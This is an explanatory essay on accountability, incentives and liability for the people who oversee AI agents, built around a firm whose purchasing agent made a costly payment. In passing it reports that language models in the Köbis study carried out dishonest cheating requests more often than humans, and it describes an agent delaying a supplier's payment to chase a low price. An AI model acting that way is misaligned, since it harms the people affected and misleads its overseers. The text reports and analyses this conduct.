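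Later experiments have further narrowed the advantage of process accountability. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it helped when people had to weigh separate pieces of information and add them up, but not when they relied on remembering similar cases. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit even in the first kind of task. In one of their experiments, 144 people estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, wings, antennae and spots. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. They were no more accurate than the others and used the same strategies, but felt less confident whenever they had to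 explain. Everyone was already earning money for accuracy, so accountability may not have made people try much harder.

The largest test supports holding people accountable for results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They told some forecasters that they would be judged only on accuracy, others only on the quality of their reasoning, and a third group on both equally. The error score in the table is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a fifty-fifty forecast on a yes-or-no question. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer every time to earn that score.

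| What forecasters answered for | Error score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The last row is the least reliable. Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately and warn that it was not a good match for the others. Its members also got no feedback, so they may have done worse because they couldn't learn from their mistakes, regardless of accountability. The comparison between accountability for accuracy and accountability for reasoning is more reliable because forecasters were randomly assigned to those groups. Those who answered for their reasoning did have one advantage, in that their written explanations were more useful to other people.

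None of these forecasters had to bear the consequences of a North Korean missile launch, but they had a score and a ranking at stake, and they received a new accuracy score about three times a month. Routine payments by an AI agent could provide feedback at least that often, so it would be reasonable to judge a reviewer of those payments by results. A reviewer hired to prevent a disaster that might happen once in ten years would get no such feedback, so an employer would have to look at how that person carried out the checks.

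### Defensive medicine

People who must answer for a bad result may choose whatever is easiest to defend. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people deciding for others prefer a sure gain partly because the other person might blame them if a gamble failed.

The best-studied example is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests and treatment, or avoid difficult patients, mainly to reduce the risk of being sued. A doctor who sends a patient home without a scan may face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to have a tumour, but patients seldom sue over a scan they didn't need. Doctors therefore have a personal reason to order too many scans.

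In a 2005 study by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of the 824 specialists surveyed in Pennsylvania said they practised defensive medicine. That figure shows how common worry about lawsuits was, but it is a poor guide to how much defensive medicine cost, and doctors who wanted protection from lawsuits had a motive to exaggerate. Better evidence comes from changes in how easily patients could sue. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) examined the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that passed laws directly limiting doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

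Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military in years when service members could not sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families could. Removing the threat of a lawsuit reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, and Frakes and Gruber could not detect any harm to patients. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2010) estimated that defensive medicine cost $45.6 billion nationwide in 2008, or about 2% of health spending, though they acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain.

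These doctors resemble the overexposed overseer in the care model, who takes more care than is worthwhile. Some of their care is wasted, but much less than the 93% might suggest. The studies also don't show that doctors would do equally good work with nothing at stake, because military doctors whose patients couldn't sue still had commanding officers, medical licences and reputations. The comparison suggests that for people who already have those reasons to be careful, the threat of a lawsuit adds cost and little detectable safety.

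Merely reminding people of the law seems to have less effect. *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and risky medical options. A score of 1 meant that they always chose the safe option. When the stakes were large, participants scored 0.67 when choosing for another person and 0.55 when choosing for themselves. Those prompted to think about legal accountability scored 0.62 and 0.47. They were still more cautious for others than for themselves, but the prompt had not made them any more cautious. They only had to imagine being sued, and a real lawsuit would probably affect them more.

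Like a doctor practising defensive medicine, the reviewer who freezes every unusual payment avoids blame at the expense of others, in this case the firm's suppliers. The contractor could correct this by counting wrongly frozen payments as errors too, so that the reviewer is accountable for the haulier's missed payroll as well as for the ovens.

### Accountability and trust in machines

An overseer of an AI agent also has to avoid relying on it too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this problem in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) by having students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, with help from a computer that was sometimes wrong. The students could miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it, or follow the computer's advice even though the gauges contradicted it.

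Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Those who answered for a narrower part of the job, such as how fast they responded, did not improve in the same way. Accountability can therefore make people check a machine more thoroughly if they answer for something that checking improves. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of payments cleared in a shift is accountable for speed, which checking does not improve.

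The students were in no danger, and they could catch the computer's mistakes just by looking at the gauges in front of them. The task was also far simpler than reviewing the work of a modern AI agent, which may give a fluent explanation for a bad decision. The experiment is good evidence that accountability can increase checking, but weaker evidence that the extra checking would catch an agent's errors.

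Checking comes after an AI agent has received its instructions, and people can misbehave when they give them. Nils Köbis and colleagues investigated this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it for them and could instruct it in one of three ways:

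- They could write explicit rules, stating what the machine should report for each number.
- They could choose the examples it learned from, which came from honest or dishonest reporters.
- They could set a general goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had an AI report the rolls, about 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, roughly half if they gave it training examples, and only 12% to 16% if they gave it a general goal. The same money was available each time, so what people stood to gain or lose cannot explain the drop. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to tell it or spell it out.

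Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language, for the die task and for another task that involved reporting income for tax. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other humans to, but the AI language models were far more likely than humans to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

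Rolling a die is very different from running a warehouse, and the cheating took money only from a research budget. But the buyer at the importing firm gave the kind of instruction that produced the most cheating, a general goal. Asking for "the lowest price" spared the buyer from writing "pay the haulier late if you have to". If the firm made its buyers state which bills the agent may delay, some of them would probably hesitate. This requirement would cost the firm very little, and it would affect the person with the most influence over what the agent does next.

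### What a stake cannot supply

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues of what an overseer of an AI system needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. An overseer who lacks any one of these is not effective, however strong the other three are.

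Having something to lose mainly affects an overseer's motivation. It may weaken their self-control if it makes them anxious. Anger has a similar effect, as in the war games where players had lost a crew. The risk of loss can lead overseers to learn more only if there is something to find out and time to find it, as there was for the students with their gauges.

Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check student test grades given by an AI system that used OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each expert had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others looked for the kinds of answer that the system tended to misgrade, or concentrated on borderline cases, and were happier with the result. The researchers did not vary what the experts stood to lose or measure how many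 errors each approach caught. But a fine for every missed error would not have given the experts more time, and might well have pushed more of them to check every answer.

When a task confuses people, more accountability can even make their errors worse. In *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, Demnitz (2020) had participants decide from a weather forecast whether to salt icy roads. In an earlier version of the task, salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six. People salted too rarely. Demnitz found that among participants deciding for a stranger, those who had to justify their choices were less cautious than those who didn't. They may have been defending a mistaken rule of thumb, and having more to lose doesn't show people where the threshold is. Demnitz found no such pattern in a similar task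 about planting crops, so the result needs repeating.

For the reviewer at the importing firm, the most promising kind of exposure is mild. At the start of a shift, the contractor could announce that a colleague who knows the suppliers will go through ten of the day's decisions, both approvals and freezes, and ask for the reasons behind each. The reviewer would not know which ten, or what the colleague thought of them, and would hear about any mistakes the next morning. This would probably make the reviewer more attentive, but if the log shows only the manufacturer's name and the sum of €60,000, the reviewer still could not tell from it that the firm can't legally sell the ovens.

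## The opposite principle: overseers with nothing at stake

If the importing firm's contractor paid a bonus for every shift without mistakes, the colleague who checks the reviewer's decisions would lose money by finding a mistake. Judges and auditors are supposed to avoid this problem by having no stake in the outcome, and people trust them partly for that reason. This principle conflicts with the case for making overseers share the risks, at least for some kinds of oversight.

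### A judge with a reason to convict

Lawyers express the principle in the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own case." In 1852, the House of Lords ruled that owning shares in a canal company should have disqualified the Lord Chancellor from judging the company's case, even though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned a more direct stake. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for possessing alcohol anywhere in their county, without a jury. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill convicted a man named Tumey, fined him $100 and ordered him to stay in prison until he paid. Tumey also owed $12 in costs, which went to Pugh. Pugh would have received nothing if he had acquitted him. In less than eight months of 1923, Pugh made $696.35 from such cases on top of his salary.

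The village also profited, putting more than $7,000 from fines into its general and safety funds over the same months, or about $6.50 per resident. When a majority of voters signed a petition against the arrangement, Pugh replied that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Taft accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but objected to any procedure that offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Pugh's responsibility for the village's finances was a second reason to disqualify him. Ohio's lawyers argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

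Pugh was an exposed overseer, since he lost $12 whenever he acquitted someone. He also owned a house in the village, which gained from convictions, while Tumey was arrested in another village. Pugh therefore had a strong incentive to convict rather than to reach the right verdict.

Taft accepted that a judge could have a tiny interest in the outcome. He discussed an older case from Charleston, where a city judge could impose a fine of up to $20 that went to the city. In a city of 10,000 people, each resident's share of a $20 fine would be a fifth of a cent, too little to influence anyone. A year after *Tumey*, in *Dugan v. State of Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the mayor of Xenia, a larger town, to act as judge.

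Taft also accepted that a state may reward informers and employ detectives. North College Hill gave its detectives 15% of the fines collected. Such a reward can encourage people to look for offences, and an impartial judge can then reject a weak case. Pugh's stake was more dangerous because a higher court could overturn his findings of fact only if they were clearly unreasonable.

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that people take the maxim too far. He points out that many legislatures set their own members' salaries and that judges rule on the limits of judges' power. Sometimes nobody impartial is available. In other cases an impartial person would know less, work less hard or be less independent, and these drawbacks may outweigh the benefit of impartiality. He concludes that a conflict of interest isn't enough to condemn an arrangement,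 and that one also has to ask whether removing the conflict would make the decisions better overall.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and testing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

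Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
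- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

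The table compares the old system with the second-year one. It also includes a flat fee without checks, which the researchers did not try.

| System | If the auditor reports low pollution | If the auditor reports high pollution | If the auditor invents the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | Fee, and a good chance of more work | Fee, but the factory may hire someone else next time | Saves the cost of sampling |
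| Flat fee, no checks | 45,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, and saves the cost of sampling |
| Flat fee, checks and pay for accuracy | Up to 52,500 rupees if accurate | Up to 52,500 rupees if accurate | Probably 35,000 rupees |

Under the old system, auditors had a stake in favorable results, because an unfavorable report could lose them a client. A flat fee removes that stake but gives them no reason to do the work. Pay for accuracy gives them a stake in being right, whatever the result. None of these systems changed how much the auditors themselves would suffer from the pollution.

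The colleges also measured pollution at factories under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, whereas auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as meeting the standard. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

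Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. So the result cannot be due to more honest auditors choosing to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a factory exceeded the limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for factories just above the limit.

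The auditors could report pollution accurately without suffering from it, but the factory owners reduced it only when they feared a penalty. The experiment therefore supports exposing the people who control a risk to penalties and keeping the people who measure it independent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy mattered in itself, because the pollution auditors reported rose sharply when that pay began. But it began at the same time for every factory in the new system, so other changes that year could have contributed to the rise. The researchers also warn that the colleges might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

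Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat because a second person could repeat the measurement. When only part of a job can be checked this way, such pay can draw effort away from the parts that can't.

The reviewer of the importing firm's AI agent is in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors under the old system. The firm hired the contractor and can replace it, so the contractor has a reason not to annoy the firm by freezing payments or questioning the delay in paying the haulier. Copying the experiment would require somebody other than the firm to choose the contractor and pay it the same fee however many payments the reviewer froze. A second reviewer would repeat a fifth of the checks without warning.

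### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, has tried to give people without a financial stake power over its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the arrangement, which the company set out in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single special share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the directors. The share gives them no claim on the company's profits, and they may not directly hold Anthropic stock. They could still hold an interest through an investment fund, but it would usually be tiny.

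The seven founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. That share also pays nothing, but each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The founders therefore have both votes and a large financial stake, while the trustees have only votes.

The case for the Trust is that shareholders profit when an AI company sells a risky product, while other people may bear much of the harm, so directors who answer only to shareholders would have a reason to accept too much risk. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as a way to insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests with stockholders'.

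One objection is that the Trust may have less power than it appears to. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the trustees must act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that the written rules may not match who has power in practice. A vacancy on the board can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust could elect four of the seven directors before the share sale, but one of those seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

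It is also unclear who can remove the trustees, because the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. loops presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. If so, the trustees would have a reason to avoid angering shareholders, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the factories.

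Vermeule's point about expertise applies here too. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None made their name by building AI systems. People who have built them would understand the risks better, but many of those people have worked for AI companies or own shares in one. The trustees probably depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models.

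The hardest problem is motivating trustees to be diligent. A trustee loses no money by skimming the board papers or keeping an ineffective director. Trustees do have reputations to protect, need their colleagues' votes to stay on, and may care about the work. But reputation is a weak motive when outsiders can't see what a trustee did. Financially, trustees are closest to the middle row of the Gujarat table, since they have no stake in the answer and no visible reward for getting it right.

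Checking the trustees' accuracy would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of good judgement. The trustees could publish their reasons for choosing or keeping a director and let outside experts examine a sample of those decisions. They could also record forecasts of how likely the more common harms are and let somebody score them.

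### A captain and a port inspector

Suppose a cargo ship with a crew of 20 is about to leave port. One of its two steering pumps is faulty, and a gale is forecast. Waiting for a repair will cost the owner €30,000 a day. The captain wants to sail, but a port inspector with the power to hold the ship thinks it should wait.

The captain knows how the ship handles and will be on board if the other pump fails. The captain's willingness to sail is therefore good evidence that the crew will probably be safe, though the owner's schedule may also influence the captain's decision. It is much weaker evidence that the risk to the coast is acceptable, because a fuel spill could ruin the fishing towns without hurting the crew. The inspector should listen to the captain about how well the other pump works, but should be the one to decide whether the coast has to bear the risk.

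If the inspector is satisfied but the captain refuses to sail, the captain's decision should stand. Otherwise, the inspector would be sending other people into danger without sharing it, based on a short visit to a ship the captain knows well. Refusing costs the owner money but doesn't endanger the coast or the crew.

This lets either of them stop the voyage, so it goes ahead only if both agree. Suppose that, working separately, each would stop 80% of unsafe voyages and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of unsafe voyages will get past both of them, compared with 20% for either alone, but they will wrongly delay almost 10% of safe voyages. That is worthwhile if a wreck is far worse than a delay. It is less worthwhile if both rely on the same false maintenance record, because they will then tend to miss the same faults.

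The inspector is useful only with the right incentives. If the port paid a fee for every ship held, the inspector would be in Pugh's position. An inspector chosen and paid by the shipowner would have an incentive to be lenient and let ships go, as Gujarat's auditors had an incentive to be lenient. An inspector who would take the blame for a wreck but never for a needless delay would hold too many ships. It would be better to pay the inspector the same whether the ship sails or stays, and have a second inspector re-examine some ships, including some that the first had held.

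Once the ship is at sea, the captain should take over most decisions. If the second pump fails in the gale, somebody has to choose a course and organise repairs within minutes, and the inspector has neither the time nor the information. The captain's interests also largely match everyone else's at that point.

Those interests diverge again if the ship, like the damaged tanker, needs shelter in a bay. The local mayor will want to keep it out, so a national official with no stake in the ship or the bay would judge better than the captain or the mayor, if there is time to ask. The official can also decide in advance which bays a damaged ship may use, so that a captain with only minutes to spare does not have to choose alone.

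## Liability: making an absent person bear the loss

If a damaged tanker breaks up in a bay, the fishing towns can claim compensation from its owner, who may never have seen the ship. Liability is the main way to make someone who is not on board share the risk, which makes it especially important for AI agents. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the case that a company that will have to pay for harm has a financial reason to find risks and build protections before it releases a product. The strength of that incentive depends on what victims have to prove, whether the company has the money, and whether it can get somebody else to pay.

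### Four rules and one bad payment

The importing firm's AI agent lost the firm its €60,000 deposit and the haulier its €20,000 contract. Lawyers would consider several rules, and each directs the claim to a different party.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom one owed that care. American courts often test it with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, and which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to the overseers of AI. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

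*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a one-hour delay on payments to new suppliers would have cost the firm €300 a year and made an €80,000 loss one percentage point less likely. The delay would have reduced the expected loss by €800, so omitting it was negligent. The firm could not reasonably have been expected to hire a second reviewer for €40,000 to achieve the same reduction. Real cases are rarely this clear. Htin points out that nobody knows how much effort it takes to catch an AI system's mistakes, so courts may assume that any accident proves carelessness.

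The manager can also be negligent long before the payment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses two older American doctrines that would apply to the manager. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it properly.

The haulier suffered no injury or property damage, only a financial loss. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for such losses, because one late payment can cause a long chain of them. The haulier has a contract with the firm, so it would probably claim under that first. EU law entitles a business that is paid late to interest at eight percentage points above the central bank's rate, plus at least €40. On a €10,000 invoice paid a week late, at 10% a year, that comes to about €59. To recover the €20,000, the haulier would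 generally have to show that the firm could have foreseen the loss of the contract.

Strict liability requires people to pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. Legal systems traditionally reserve it for activities such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. If a law imposed it on businesses that use AI agents and covered financial losses, the firm would owe the haulier €20,000 even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

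Vicarious liability is a duty to pay for a wrong that someone else committed, most often an employee at work. If the reviewer carelessly let the deposit through, the contractor would be liable as the reviewer's employer. The importing firm usually wouldn't be, because it hired the contractor and not the reviewer. Some scholars want to treat an AI agent like an employee, but LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit one.

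Product liability is a duty to pay for harm from a defective product, and it falls mainly on the maker. The victim must show that the product was defective, but usually not that the maker was careless. Here the developer would argue that its agent did as the buyer asked and found the lowest price. The firm would reply that a purchasing agent should check whether goods are legal before paying for them.

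| Rule | What the haulier would have to show | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody took too little care, and the law protects the haulier against this kind of loss | The firm, or perhaps the contractor |
| Strict liability | The agent's action caused the loss | Whoever the statute names |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong at work | The employee's employer |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the law covers this kind of loss | The developer |

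### People who cannot pay

A victim can win in court and still receive very little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $40,000 who risks causing $1,000,000 of harm can lose only $40,000, so they act as if they bore 4% of the loss. In the care model, a person who bore 4% of the loss took one unit of care, when nine were worth taking.

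Shavell proved that negligence deals with this problem better than strict liability. A person who takes enough care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Negligence therefore rewards the last bit of effort much more.

In the care model, suppose that under negligence a court requires nine units of care, which cost $9,000. Under strict liability, the cheapest choice for a person with $250,000 is to take four units for $4,000 and accept a 2% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $5,000. That total is also $9,000, so under negligence anyone with more than $250,000 does better to take all nine units and avoid liability. Under strict liability, only someone who could pay the full $1,000,000 would take that much care. Under either rule, the cheapest choice for a person with $40,000 is one unit of care, at a total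 expected cost of $3,000.

This advantage depends on whether judges can tell how careful somebody was, and on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell treated care as effort, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the comparison between the two rules can change when care costs money.

Another weakness of negligence law is that people who take reasonable care don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have no financial reason to ask whether they should be doing the activity at all. If the importing firm supervises its agent to the required standard, negligence law gives it no reason to limit how many payments the agent makes, even though each one adds some risk.

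Company law deliberately creates parties with few assets. Limited liability protects shareholders' other property, which encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run. It also lets a wealthy company put a risky activity into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts can make the parent company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they do so sparingly. In shipping, each ship commonly belongs to its own company.

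Shipowners can also limit what they pay according to the size of the ship. Under the main international convention, with the limits that countries agreed in 2012, the owner of a 20,000-ton ship can cap claims for property damage from one accident at roughly $17 million. A separate cap for deaths and injuries is about twice as high. If the ship does $170 million of damage to a harbour, its owner pays about a tenth of that, and would pay no more if the damage were greater. The owner loses this protection only by causing the loss deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

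An older rule in the United States can limit a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage. In 2024, the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. Its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Maryland's first estimate for replacing the bridge was at least $1.7 billion.

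A separate convention on oil spills makes a tanker's owner strictly liable up to a cap and requires the owner to carry insurance. Victims generally cannot claim from the captain or crew. The captain, who was on board, may still face prosecution, but the absent owner has to compensate the fishing towns.

### What insurance removes and what insurers put back

If an insurer would pay the whole of a $1,000,000 claim, the customer's share of the loss falls to zero, and with it the financial reason to be careful. Insurers restore some of the customer's exposure in four main ways:

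- **Deductibles.** A customer who pays the first $50,000 of any claim again bears 5% of a $1,000,000 loss.
- **Pricing.** A claim makes later cover more expensive. If the premium rises by $20,000 a year for five years, the customer bears another 10%.
- **Conditions.** The insurer can refuse to pay if the customer switched off a spending limit or failed to keep logs. The customer then bears the entire loss, as far as its assets allow.
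- **Inspection.** The insurer examines the customer's precautions before it sells the policy, and perhaps again during the year. Inspection doesn't itself expose the customer to the loss, but it lets the insurer set the price and conditions by what the customer actually does.

In Shavell's analysis, the result depends on whether insurers can observe how much care the customer takes. If they can, and charge accordingly, a fully insured customer takes the right amount. If they cannot, and the law requires full cover, a self-interested customer takes no care at all, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell expected insurers to have little trouble checking that a power company had installed a safety device, but more trouble judging how well it trained its operators. For an AI agent, an insurer could easily verify a spending limit or a delay on payments, but would find it much harder to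 tell how attentively the reviewer reads the log.

The fewer assets people have, the less reason they have to buy liability insurance. If a person with $40,000 buys $1,000,000 of cover, 96% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Many legal systems therefore make insurance compulsory for drivers. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that such rules can improve people's decisions about whether to take up a risky activity, but can also shut out people with few assets.

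A minimum-asset rule can exclude too many people. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of harm but, because accidents are unlikely, has an expected loss of about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could afford the expected loss. For a small business with an AI agent, compulsory insurance would be less restrictive, provided that an insurer was willing to sell it a policy.

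Htin sees insurers as potential regulators of AI. A firm will adopt a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums, so a well-priced policy applies Hand's formula before anything goes wrong. Insurers also receive claims from many firms and can notice patterns that no single firm would see. But they have only a short record of claims about AI agents. They also rely on most of their customers not having the same accident at the same time. The same underlying model may run in thousands of businesses, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week.

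Insurers responded by withdrawing some cover and selling new kinds. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a business's general liability policy, the policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or certain other harms arising from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, one that applies to almost any use of AI.

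Specialist companies sell coverage for the risks that the exclusions remove. Armilla offers policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when an AI system performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and testing.

The importing firm might have no cover even without an exclusion, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and the agent caused neither. The firm would need a policy that covers professional mistakes or the agent's performance. Without one, it would have more reason to supervise the agent, but the haulier could collect only what the firm could afford.

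### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products. The new directive explicitly covers software. The preamble to the final text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether the system runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

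A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court can ease that burden. If a developer refuses to disclose evidence that the directive requires, the court will presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. In either case, the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

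The directive also connects liability to control. A developer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that come from its updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person. But it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some cases.

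None of this helps the importing firm or the haulier, since the rules "don't help companies bring suits" (Bloomberg Law, *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*). Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. A purely financial loss is not enough, so the haulier's drivers could not claim for late wages either.

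The directive could still cost the firm money. Suppose it imported the ovens from outside the EU to sell, and a defective one set fire to somebody's kitchen. The householder could claim compensation from the firm as the importer, even though an AI agent had picked the manufacturer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw no prospect of agreement among member states. A haulier suing for negligence therefore depends on national law, and may have to show how the agent came to withhold its money even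 though the firm and the developer hold the records.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. In California, the importing firm could not defend itself against the haulier by arguing that the agent decided on its own to withhold the money, though it could still argue that it had no way to foresee that the haulier would lose a contract.

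The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who think existing liability laws would work better. But there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that ordinary liability principles could adapt. He was less hopeful about criminal laws that require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them for human offenders.

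By mid-October 2026, members of Congress had produced several competing proposals. They differ most in how badly a company would have to behave before it had to pay.

Senator Josh Hawley wants to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never thought of the risk might escape liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

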